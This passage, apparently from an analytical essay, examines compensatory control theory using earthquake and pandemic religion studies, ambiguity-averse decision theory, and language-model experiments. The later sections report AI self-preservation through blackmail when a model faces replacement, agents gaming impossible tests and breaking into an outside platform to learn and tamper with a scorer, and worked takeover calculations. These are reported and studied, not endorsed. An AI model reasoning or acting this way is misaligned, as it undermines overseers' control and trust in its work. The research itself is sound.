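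Sibley and Bulbulia (2012) could test this in *Faith after an Earthquake* because the New Zealand panel had questioned people in 2009, before an earthquake devastated Christchurch in February 2011. They compared how 3,745 people answered in 2009 and in late 2011 when asked whether they identified with a religion or spiritual group. The table divides the respondents by whether they had lived in Canterbury, the region around Christchurch, before the earthquake.

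| | Canterbury (501 people) | Other regions (3,239 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious in both years | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Became religious | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Stopped being religious | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Religious in neither year | 50.7% | 48.3% |

The share of participants who were religious rose by 3.4 percentage points in Canterbury and fell by 1.6 points elsewhere. The researchers questioned the same people twice, so an influx of believers cannot explain the rise. A national trend cannot explain it either, because the share fell in the other regions.

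The result depends on a small number of converts. Of the people in Canterbury who were not religious in 2009, 43 (14.5 percent) had become religious by 2011, compared with 9.9 percent elsewhere. That is about 14 more people than expected at the rate elsewhere, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 8.9 percentage points. Only 16.6 percent of those first invited had joined the panel, and 40 percent of those who joined had dropped out by 2011. If people whose homes were destroyed were less likely to return a questionnaire, the results may miss those with the most reason to change their beliefs.

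The comparison with other regions isolates the effect of the earthquake, but not the effect of losing control. The earthquake killed 185 people and damaged about a third of the city's buildings beyond repair. Residents waited months to learn what their insurance would cover. The earthquake had also reminded them of death, the trigger in terror management theory, and many had lost money, neighbours and familiar places. Some may have joined a church for company or practical help, and the survey would have counted them as converts. Sibley and Bulbulia did not measure whether anyone felt less in control or believed that God governs events.

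Religion did not seem to protect people's health. Among people affected by the earthquake, believers, converts and lifelong unbelievers reported no clear change in satisfaction with their health, compared with similar people who were unaffected. Only those who had lost their faith reported a decline. The decline may have come first, because the people who suffered most may have found it hardest to keep believing. If religion restored a sense of order and order improved people's lives, one might expect believers to have done better than unbelievers, though satisfaction with health is a rough measure of how well people's lives were going.

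Sosis and Handwerker, whom Sibley and Bulbulia cite, came closer to measuring comfort. They found that during the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, reciting psalms was linked to lower anxiety among women who stayed in the war zone, but not among women who had moved to safety. This agrees with the idea that religion helps most with dangers people cannot control. But the women chose whether to recite and whether to leave, and calmer women may have found it easier to concentrate on a psalm.

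### Earthquakes around the world

In *Acts of God?*, Bentzen (2018) tried to separate the psychological reasons for turning to religion from the practical ones. Bentzen used surveys from 85 countries to compare districts within the same country. People living 1,000 kilometres closer to a high-risk earthquake zone scored about 6 points higher on a 0-to-100 index of religious belief. The difference was nearly as large when Bentzen left out the high-risk zones, where earthquakes do most of their damage, so ruined buildings and lost income are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

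People were also more religious near areas at risk of tsunamis and within 1,000 kilometres of areas at risk of volcanic eruptions, but the risk of tropical storms made no clear difference. Bentzen attributes this to predictability, since forecasters can see a storm coming but nobody can predict an earthquake. If suffering alone made people more religious, storms should have had an effect too, because they also kill people and destroy homes. This makes the comparison more relevant to compensatory control than anything in the Christchurch study. But storm and earthquake regions also differ in climate, history and religion, and Bentzen could not control for every difference.

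Bentzen also followed districts over time, in case those near earthquake zones had always been more religious for some unrelated reason. Between one survey and the next, the average importance of God in people's lives fell by 0.2 points out of 100 in the 327 cases where no strong earthquake had struck nearby, and rose by 1.8 points in the 39 cases where one had. In the 22 of these 39 cases where earthquakes were otherwise rare, it rose by 4.0 points, as one would expect if surprise matters. Later earthquakes did not predict earlier changes in religion, so faith was probably not already rising in places that earthquakes later hit.

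Bentzen estimates that an earthquake raised the importance of God by 7.6 points, after adjusting for trends in each country and for who took part. The raw difference was only 2.0 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. The surveys also questioned different people each time, so some of the change could reflect who moved away and who stayed, a problem the Christchurch panel does not have.

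Bentzen argues that churchgoing helps to distinguish comfort from practical need, because people looking for food or shelter would have to go to a church. Earthquakes did not significantly increase churchgoing, but the estimate was 3.4 points with a standard error of 3.0, giving a 95 percent interval of about −2.5 to 9.3. The data are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the effect on the importance of God.

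The rise in faith faded within about 12 years. Even so, people in Europe whose parents had come from countries with a high earthquake risk prayed more than those whose parents had come from safer ones. Most of these children of immigrants had probably never lived through a serious earthquake, so they seem to have learned their faith at home. A belief that once helped people cope could therefore outlast the need for it, and surveys can show more religion in dangerous places even if nobody there is currently making up for a loss of control.

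### Hard times in older records

Historical records extend the evidence to periods before opinion surveys. Bentzen cites a finding that church membership rose by 50 percent in American states struck by massive earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, compared with 1 percent in other states. Some of this difference may have other causes, because much of the affected area was frontier country, where settlers were arriving and preachers were founding new congregations.

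Belloc and colleagues, whom Bentzen also cites, found that earthquakes in medieval Italy delayed the change to self-government, but only in cities where one person held both religious and political power. Frightened citizens may have wanted to keep a ruler who was also a religious leader. But Belloc and colleagues suggest that such rulers used their subjects' fear to hold on to power, in which case the citizens need not have wanted more authority over them.

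Economic crises provide similar evidence. In *Economic Threat as a Determinant of Conversion Rates in Authoritarian and Nonauthoritarian Churches* (1972), Stephen Sales compared American churches that demanded obedience with churches that demanded less of it. Between the world wars, the stricter churches won converts at a higher rate when incomes were low, and the others did so when incomes were high. This difference is better evidence for a desire for structure than a general rise in religion would be, because both kinds of church could offer company and comfort in bad years. However, the strict churches may also have given the poor more help or recruited them more energetically.

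Vernon Padgett and Dale Jorgenson took a similar approach in *Superstition and Economic Threat* (1982) and found that German periodicals between 1918 and 1940 published more on astrology, mysticism and cults when the economy was doing badly. Published articles reflect what editors expected to sell, so they are only indirect evidence of what readers believed. Both studies also cover only about two decades, so a few unusual years, such as the Great Depression years, can produce most of the correlation. Those years brought political violence and hunger as well as a loss of control.

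### Prayer in the pandemic

The pandemic let researchers study a crisis that struck almost every country within weeks. *In COVID We Trust*, a study of Italian regions, cites Bentzen's finding that Google searches for prayer reached their highest recorded level in March 2020. *Frequency of Private Prayer Predicts Survival Over 6 Years* says the finding covered more than 90 countries, and that about 24 percent of American adults said their faith had grown stronger during the pandemic.

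The rise was too fast to be explained by slow changes in culture or population. But people also had more free time in March 2020, and many could not attend services, so some of the searches may have come from regular churchgoers looking for a substitute. *In COVID We Trust* raises both possibilities and concludes that the searches are not enough to show a general rise in religion. Search totals also do not show whether many people looked for a prayer once or fewer people looked for one every day.

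In a Polish survey described in *Bridging science and spirituality*, 21.3 percent of participants said they spent more time in prayer than before the restrictions. People who were already religious reported an increase in religious activity, so they account for at least part of the rise.

Others turned away from God. *Turning toward or away from God* points out that some people see a disaster as a punishment, feel abandoned by God and begin to doubt their religion. Compensatory control theorists have said less about this response, although it follows easily from the belief they study. If God controls everything that happens, God is also responsible for the epidemic, and not everyone will find that kind of order reassuring.

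## What decision theory says about agents averse to ambiguity

If uncertainty makes people want order and control, an artificial agent might want them too, for at least three reasons. The first is shared function, since any agent with goals can plan better in a world it can predict. The second is shared mechanism, meaning the agent contains something that works like anxiety, which order would calm. The third is imitation, since an agent trained on human writing may have learned to respond to uncertainty as people do.

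Decision theorists can test only for shared function, by working out which choices serve an agent's goals. Testing for a shared mechanism would take evidence about the agent's inner workings, and testing for imitation would take experiments on language models.

### Paying for control but not for knowledge

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule for an agent averse to ambiguity in 1989. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It rates each option by its expected utility under whichever distribution is worst for that option:

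*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over all *P* in the set 𝒫, of E[*u*(*a*) | *P*]

Here 𝒫 is the set of distributions the agent considers possible, *u*(*a*) is the utility of option *a*'s outcome, and E[*u*(*a*) | *P*] is its average under distribution *P*. The agent chooses the option with the highest *V*, which is the best average result it can guarantee. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, applies the rule to medical research. Iskandar argues that it suits a regulator who wants a conclusion that holds under every estimate the evidence allows, but that it can be very cautious when 𝒫 is wide.

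Suppose an agent can take either $40 or a bet that pays $100 with probability *p*, and it knows only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent values money in proportion to the amount, so it is not risk averse. The maxmin agent judges the bet by its lowest possible expected value, which is $30, so it takes the $40.

If the agent could learn *p* first, it would bet when *p* was above 0.4 and otherwise take the $40. In the worst case, *p* is 0.4 or less and the agent gets the same $40 it could have taken without learning *p*, so it would pay nothing for the information. But it would pay up to $10 to have *p* fixed at 0.5, because the bet would then be worth $50.

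By contrast, an agent that maximises expected value and considers every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely values the bet at $50 and takes it, so fixing *p* at 0.5 gains it nothing. Learning *p* helps it when *p* is below 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time. It then switches to the $40 and gains $5 on average, so the information is worth $1.25.

Aversion to ambiguity can therefore lead an agent to change the world rather than learn about it. But the maxmin agent still values some information. If it could learn whether the bet would win, it would collect $100 at least 30 percent of the time and $40 otherwise. Its expected payoff would be at least $58, so it would pay up to $18 for the information, close to the $20 the other agent would pay. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows more generally that a maxmin agent can gain from information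 about the facts that decide its payoff, if it plans its response to each signal in advance.

### Real order and imagined order

The maxmin agent also does not value certainty for its own sake. It would pay nothing to have *p* fixed at 0.35, because it would still take the $40. People sometimes accept a worse prospect for the sake of order. For example, a control threat made more of Rutjens's participants prefer the staged account of dementia to the more hopeful one. A maxmin agent would choose the staged account only if its worst case were better.

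A false pattern can comfort a person, but it doesn't benefit a maxmin agent. If the agent could make itself believe that *p* was 0.5 when the evidence still allowed anything from 0.3 to 0.7, it would take the bet, and its real guarantee would fall from $40 to $30. It would therefore pay up to $10 to avoid merely believing that *p* was 0.5, although it would also pay up to $10 to have *p* fixed at that value. Whitson and Galinsky's participants faced no such loss when they mistakenly saw images in random dots.

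Illusions can also help people by encouraging them to keep trying. A job seeker who wrongly thinks employers reward persistence may send more applications and find work as a result. An agent that takes the option with the best guaranteed outcome doesn't need this encouragement.

Shared function also fails to support the boldest claim of compensatory control theory, that losing control in one part of life makes people want order in another. It gives an agent a reason to restore order where it has lost it, but not to look for order elsewhere. Suppose the agent faces two copies of the $40 choice, with separate urns. In the first, *p* used to be 0.5 and is now uncertain. The agent would still pay exactly $10 to fix *p* in the second, because the worst cases of unrelated bets add up. A loss might change this price if it left the agent poorer and poverty made it more cautious, but that would be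 an effect of wealth.

### When aversion makes information more valuable

The result that the maxmin agent pays nothing to learn *p* depends on the $40 option. If the agent must instead bet $100 on either red, with probability *p*, or black, with probability 1 − *p*, each bet guarantees $30. An agent that learns *p* can bet on the likelier colour, which wins at least half the time, so its guarantee rises to $50. The maxmin agent would therefore pay up to $20 to learn *p*, while the agent that maximises expected value would pay only $10.

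Iskandar gives a starker example. An agent must choose between two actions with no idea which of two states the world is in. The right action gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1. The maxmin agent can guarantee only −1, but would be sure of 1 if it knew the state, so the knowledge is worth 2. The same knowledge is never worth more than 1 to an agent that assigns a single probability to each state.

Both examples assume that the agent cannot choose at random. If it could toss a coin, as in Ellsberg's original problem, it could guarantee itself an even chance without any information. Learning *p* in the example with two colours would then be worth nothing, and knowing the state in Iskandar's example would be worth 1 instead of 2. Part of the agent's apparent desire for information therefore comes from its inability to choose at random.

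The economist Arthur Snow concluded more generally in 2010 that information which resolves ambiguity is worth more to agents who are more averse to it. Snow's agents assign probabilities to the possible values of *p* and give extra weight to the bad ones, rather than considering only the worst case. In the $40 example, with a common exponential form of this weighting, the price an agent will pay to learn *p* rises from $1.25 to about $4.70 as its aversion grows, because the information protects it from the low values it worries about. At that point the agent becomes too averse to bet without knowing *p* and takes the $40 instead. The price then falls towards zero as its aversion grows further. So a moderately averse agent may be the most eager to investigate, and an extremely averse one the least.

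How the agent gets its information also matters. Anderson (2012) studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality, like a gambler facing several slot machines. The agent learns about each option only by trying it. Agents averse to ambiguity seem to undervalue what they would learn by experimenting, yet they would pay more than neutral agents to be told how good an option is. Experimenting means accepting whatever an unfamiliar machine pays out while the agent learns about it, and a pessimist expects that to be little.

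The value of information can be hard to determine for an agent with many possible probabilities. Iskandar analysed a decision about a treatment to reduce the side effects of chemotherapy, using 12 defensible combinations of evidence and mixtures of them. The value of resolving all the uncertainty ranged from £84 to £514 per patient, and which treatment was better also varied between combinations.

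### When free information does harm

An agent with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information, since it can always ignore what it finds. This guarantee can fail for an agent with a set of distributions. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which.

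Suppose 10 percent of such patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor learns whether this patient lives on the east or west side of the city. If the answer is east, the patient certainly has the disease if the east side is home to all the tuberculosis patients and no others, and certainly doesn't if they all live in the west. The truth could also be anywhere in between. The same reasoning applies if the answer is west, so either answer widens the probability from exactly 10 percent to anything from 0 to 100 percent, which statisticians call dilation.

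Before hearing the address, the doctor would have diagnosed flu and been wrong 10 percent of the time. After hearing it, a doctor who guards against the worst case can do no better than toss a coin, which will be wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address gives the best guarantee when the doctor knows nothing about how it relates to the disease. If the doctor knows something about that relation, ignoring the address may no longer be best, and with enough past records the address would become useful.

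The doctor's trouble is inconsistency over time. In the morning, ignoring the address is a good plan, but by the afternoon, with the address in hand, tossing a coin looks safer. By Iskandar's theorem, an agent is protected from this if its plan may include ignoring the signal, because free information then never has negative value. The information can do harm if the agent must base its choice on the signal. In Iskandar's example, the agent can do nothing, for a payoff of zero, or act, which gains 1 if the signal matches a hidden fact and loses 1 if it does not. The signal may always match or never match. An agent that has to act after one signal and refrain after the other acts half the time and may lose every time it does, so the expected payoff it can guarantee is −½.

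More accurate information can make matters worse. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) considers a policymaker deciding whether to approve a policy. A study will indicate whether the policy's effect elsewhere was +2 or −2, which are equally likely. The effect at home will be within 1 of the effect elsewhere. The policymaker also believes the expected effect at home is zero, so if a bad study result means −3 at home, a good one must mean +3.

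Before the study, a plan to approve the policy whatever the study finds has an expected effect of zero, the same as rejecting it. Suppose the study is perfectly accurate and the policymaker imagines the worst case separately after each result. The worst case is −3 after a bad result and +1 after a good one, which average to −1, so the plan looks worse than rejecting the policy. But these worst cases can't both be true, because if the effect is −3 after a bad result, it is +3 after a good one. A useless study wouldn't cause this problem, which grows steadily with the study's accuracy. Lim proves that the problem disappears under a condition that roughly means the policymaker's fears about one result place no limits on those about the other. Otherwise, Lim advises against reassessing the worst case after the data arrive.

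*Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2015) shows that an agent that stays consistent over time dislikes partial information exactly when its preferences meet a condition closely related to ambiguity aversion. An urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix shows why. A bet on "black or yellow" has a two in three chance of winning, whatever the mix. If someone first reveals that the ball isn't yellow, the bet depends on black alone, and its chance of winning could be anything from zero to two in three. Betting on both colors was a hedge because their unknown odds cancelled out, and the information removes that hedge.

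People also seem to react when information prevents them from hedging. *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* reports an experiment in which such information had a negative value, and in which the value people put on information was correlated with their ambiguity aversion. An agent without feelings could have this motive, so it differs from that of investors who avoid looking at their portfolios after the market falls.

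### Whether such an agent would seek power

The maxmin agent in the $40 example pays for control over *p* because control removes the bad possibilities. People are a large source of bad possibilities for an artificial agent, since they may switch it off, retrain it or break a promise to it. If it controlled them, it would have fewer such possibilities to allow for.

A good enough safe option removes this motive. Without the safe $40, the maxmin agent would pay up to $20 to have *p* fixed at 0.5. With it, the agent would pay up to $10, and with a safe $50 it would pay nothing.

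Trying to seize control is also ambiguous. Suppose an attempt pays the agent $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.9. The attempt's lowest expected value is $20, so the maxmin agent takes the $40. An agent that considers all those chances equally likely values the attempt at $55, more than the original bet, and goes ahead.

The ranking reverses if the peaceful option is the more ambiguous one. Suppose people promise the agent $80, and the chance that they keep their word is between 0.1 and 1. The agent's chance of seizing the $100 is between 0.3 and 0.4. Averaged over these ranges, the promise is worth $44 and the attempt $35, so an agent that maximises expected value would wait. The maxmin agent compares the worst-case expected values, $8 and $30, and tries to seize the $100. Ambiguity aversion is therefore most worrying in an agent that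 understands its own abilities well but finds people hard to predict.

An agent averse to ambiguity will still gamble if the prize is large enough, unless its worst-case chance of success is zero. If that chance is one in a million, any prize above $40 million beats a safe $40. Maxmin expected utility does not specify which probabilities belong in the agent's set, so it leaves open whether the set includes zero.

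### The proposal to make AIs risk averse

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought report by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The maxmin agent in the earlier example would take the bet because it is averse to ambiguity but not to risk.

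Their example AI has the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $394 brings it to 0.98. If it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 percent chance that people will pay it $394 for cooperating, then cooperating is very slightly better, however much the universe is worth.

The main aim is a safeguard in case an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Developers could then pay it to cooperate, reveal its goals or help with safety research. The AI's risk aversion must be neither too weak nor too strong. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than wait for a 51 percent chance of being paid $394.

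The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and ambiguity complicates that comparison. Suppose the AI puts its chance of successful rebellion between 30 and 70 percent and its chance of payment between 20 and 100 percent. If it goes by the midpoints, payment is likelier, at 60 percent to 50, and about $180 is enough. If it goes by the worst cases, rebellion is likelier, at 30 percent to 20, and no sum is enough. Forethought recommends public commitments and a long record of keeping promises to AIs, which would matter more to an AI averse to ambiguity than the size of the offer.

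Risk aversion learned from clear odds might also fail to carry over to unclear ones. The report raises the possibility of an AI that is risk averse when playing roulette but not when considering rebellion. One of its training methods is meant to avoid this by paying the AI according to its reward throughout ordinary training, so that developers never need to know what probabilities it assigns. But that method rewards the AI for doing well under the true odds of its training environment, and does not determine what the AI will do when it cannot estimate the odds.

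A risk-averse AI might still seize power to prevent a disaster, because it gives great weight to very bad outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one. In their example, an AI faces a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt succeeds half the time, so it leaves a 10 percent risk. Cooperation leaves the full 20 percent, but in 51 percent of those cases the AI has been paid and can use the money to offset some of the harm. The risk of a catastrophe it can do nothing about is then 9.8 percent, slightly lower than with a takeover attempt, so the AI cooperates.

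They give a similar answer to the worry that an AI would take over to make the future less variable. In a version of the example where the AI wants paperclips, allowing for any amount of variability raises the necessary payment from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth. Both replies are sound on their own assumptions, but again depend on payment being more likely than successful rebellion. An AI that judges each option by its worst case might reject that premise, even if it is true on average.

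Critics in *risk averse ais*, a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, doubt that it would restrain stronger systems. One argues that a strong AI would reduce its risk most by taking over decisively, so that people could no longer interfere with what it values. A defender replies that an AI sure of a salary worth $800 would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 percent. The defender concedes that takeover may eventually become the most reliable course, but argues that people could buy a lot of useful safety work before then.

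The delay itself could be harmful. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that if AIs rebel only when they are sure to win, people lose the warning that a failed attempt would give. The reply is that an AI paid to reveal its goals would provide similar evidence without the damage. One of the LessWrong critics thinks a failed takeover would convince far more people than a complicated laboratory demonstration. That seems right, but getting that evidence would require letting AIs make attempts that might succeed.

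The same critic suspects that training might produce AIs so cautious that they never take risks, including the risk of accepting a deal. An AI averse to ambiguity would have a particular reason to refuse the earliest offers, because developers would not yet have a record of keeping such promises.

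## Experiments and incidents with language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting text that people wrote. If imitation passes human reactions on to machines, language models should be the first to show them, for example by avoiding unknown odds or favoring patterns as people do. Showing that they share the human mechanism would require evidence of an internal state that arises when the model loses control, changes what the model does, and subsides when the model encounters order.

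### Models at Ellsberg's urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on classic problems from behavioural economics. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small, publicly downloadable model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the ambiguity test, the model chose between a bet with 50–50 odds and a bet with unknown odds and the same prize. Tak and colleagues describe such reasoning models' aversion to the unknown odds as near-complete. In the typical experiment on people, about 59 percent avoid the bet with unknown odds.

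The same model showed almost no aversion to risk. When Tak and colleagues stated the odds and offered a sure sum instead of the gamble, Qwen3 almost always chose whichever option was worth more on average. The maxmin agent in the $40 example would do the same.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 had no preference between the urns. The two bets were equal in value, so a model that always settles ties in favour of the known option would look completely averse to ambiguity. Some models settle ties this way when choosing between a gamble and a sure thing. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched to the sure amount at 9.49 tokens on average, which implies that it gambled when the sure amount was 9 but took a sure 10 over a gamble with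 the same expected value. Offering a slightly larger prize for the unknown urn, as some experiments on people have done, would show whether Qwen3 has a real preference.

Imitating people could also make a model avoid ambiguity almost every time, even if people's own aversion to it is moderate. If 59 percent of people choose the known urn and a model always gives the most common answer, it will choose that urn every time. The Ellsberg problem is also famous, so a model's training data probably includes many accounts of what people choose.

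Tak and colleagues then tried to make Qwen3 sad, because an earlier study had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. In one method, they prompted the model to take on the emotion. In the other, called steering, they added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The prompt made the model slightly more averse to ambiguity. Like sadness in people, steering made it less averse, especially when the stakes were high.

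The models' written reasoning suggests why prompting and steering differ. Prompted models imitated emotion rather deliberately, reasoning calmly about what an emotional person would do. In an example with fear instead of sadness, the model works out that the gamble is better, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Steering affected the reasoning itself, which looks more like a change of state. But when a model nearly always picks the known urn, anything that makes its choices more erratic will reduce its apparent aversion. Tak and colleagues found that steering also made choices somewhat less coherent. Steering with a meaningless pattern of the same strength would help to separate the effect of sadness from that of disruption.

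The urn experiments used small models, imaginary money and one family of wordings, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Mikaelson and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but always told them the odds. Newer models were mostly closer to risk neutrality. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

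Opus 5, the main exception, was more risk averse. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together or separately, while GPT-5.6's did not change. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Greater ability therefore doesn't determine a model's attitude to risk, and training probably matters a good deal. The bets could not show whether any of these models avoids ambiguity, as distinct from risk.

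### False patterns and premature answers

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three of Whitson and Galinsky's tasks for nine models, with 100 people per task for comparison. In one task, participants read 26 statements about a larger community of animals and 13 about a smaller one, with the same proportion of good behaviour in each, and chose a teammate from either. Another task used two companies in the same way. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly two events were connected, such as a burst of emails and a promotion decision.

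| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models see illusory patterns more readily than people do, but choosing the larger community does not require an illusion. Suppose a reader first assumes that every proportion of good behaviour is equally likely. After 18 good acts out of 26, the best estimate of the chance that the next act is good is 19/28, or 67.9 percent. After 9 out of 13, it is 10/15, or 66.7 percent. The larger community is therefore a slightly better choice.

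A control experiment reversed this small advantage by giving the larger community 16 good acts out of 24, for an estimate of 65.4 percent. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31 percent of the time. Choosing the larger community is a mistake by expected value, but ambiguity aversion would also lead to it, because the model accepted an estimate about one percentage point lower to deal with the group it had more information about. Ambiguity aversion could also explain the result of Whitson and Galinsky's stock-market experiment.

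The ratings of connected events are better evidence that models saw a false pattern, though it is debatable whether 4, labelled "uncertain", is the right answer to a suggestive story. Models may have learned that writers seldom mention a burst of emails for no reason. Their ratings did change with the evidence. GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.55 when the promotion decision came before the emails, and rose to 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision. Mai and colleagues also excluded noncommittal answers, so their results omit cases where a model declined to choose between two equally good groups, which was arguably the most sensible response.

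A reminder to consider uncertainty reduced the ratings. In three open models, it strengthened internal features linked to weighing evidence and considering alternatives. When Mai and colleagues steered Llama-8B with the features that the reminder had changed most, its rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48 without any reminder. So the error seems to come at least partly from careless analysis. Whitson and Galinsky, by contrast, reduced false pattern perception through self-affirmation, without any advice on reasoning. But Mai and colleagues looked for features that respond to a reminder about reasoning, a method unlikely to find anything like distress. They also did not vary how much control a model had, so their results cannot show that losing control makes a model see more patterns.

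*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) reports a related error. All three models it tested inferred that one thing caused another when the evidence did not support that conclusion.

The closest thing to a need for closure in language models is their tendency to decide what other people meant when it is unclear. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families responded to ambiguous social situations, and only 9 of 72 responses left the ambiguity intact. The rest replaced it with a definite account or advice. A person might do this out of discomfort with not knowing, but a model may do it because its developers trained it to be helpful and "it could mean several things" seldom satisfies a user. To show that a model wants closure, researchers would have to show that it gives up something, such as accuracy or reward, to reach an answer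 sooner.

### Something that works like desperation

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with that emotion. These vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the reported dose rose to a dangerous level.

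The vectors also affected behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which the model learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of these scenarios. Steering the model towards desperation raised the rate, and steering it towards calm lowered the rate.

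Another test comes closer to a loss of control. The model had to write code that met impossible requirements, so no legitimate action could change the result. This fits Baratta and colleagues' definition of a lack of control. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the trick had worked. Steering confirmed that desperation made such cheating more likely.

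This is only part of the evidence needed to show a shared mechanism. The model responded by trying to get the result another way, which Rothbaum and colleagues would call primary control. Nobody tested whether its preference for rules, hierarchies or simple explanations also increased, or whether any of these would have calmed it. Its "negative" emotions also did not all affect its behavior in the same way. Reducing nervousness made blackmail more likely, apparently by removing hesitation. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no emotional state that persisted in its activity, though it can use earlier parts of a conversation to keep track of one.

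*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situation that usually causes it. The "desperate" vector might encode something like "no acceptable way out". Steering would then make the model act as if it were in such a situation, without creating any inner tension for order to relieve. In either case, the model seems to have learned these vectors largely from human writing, so imitation and shared mechanism may not be separate explanations. In learning to predict frightened people, a model could develop mechanisms that serve some of the functions of fear.

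### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but believed, apparently wrongly, that the automatic scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the same investigation, reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked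 so they could deceive or tamper with it.

The agents were certainly trying to reduce uncertainty, but the information also had a practical use. Suppose an agent has two ways to fake a pass, and exactly one will fool the scorer, with even odds on which. Learning how the scorer works would raise the agent's chance of passing from 50 to 100 percent. That information would be useful to any agent trying to pass, whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

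The agents' behavior would suggest a felt need for order only if they sought information that could not help them or took comfort in some order unrelated to their tasks. Neither METR nor Greenblatt reports either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, whereas agents averse to ambiguity tend to undervalue experiments with uncertain results.

### Simulated people who lose control

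The closest experiment to a direct test of compensatory control uses "digital twins", models that read a person's survey answers and then answer questions as that person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), half of 1,000 people and their twins wrote about gratitude and the other half about control. Those who wrote about control recalled either an event they had controlled or one they had not, then rated their agreement with eight statements about wanting predictability, taken from research on the need for closure. Fan (2026) repeated this in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, playing 100 of the people.

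Recalling a lack of control lowered the sense of control by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale among human participants, 0.63 in Llama's simulations and 1.00 among the original twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. The desire for predictability rose by 0.25, 0.13 and 0.05 points respectively. The simulations exaggerated the drop in sense of control and understated the rise in desire for predictability, which is the effect that matters for the theory. A model can easily infer that someone who has just described being helpless should report little control, but it is less obvious that this person should also want more predictability. Llama's increase in desire for predictability was not significant, and its 95 percent interval, from about −0.07 to 0.33, includes the increase found in people.

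Fan also steered Llama directly, without the writing, using the difference between its activations for human stories about lacking control and for human stories about having control.

| What Llama did or underwent | Sense of control | Desire for predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about lacking control | 3.90 | 5.50 |
| Wrote about being in control | 4.53 | 5.38 |
| No writing and no steering | 4.25 | 5.29 |
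| Weakest steering towards lack of control | 3.14 | 5.28 |
| Strongest steering towards lack of control | 2.39 | 4.75 |
| Moderate steering towards being in control | 4.79 | 4.73 |

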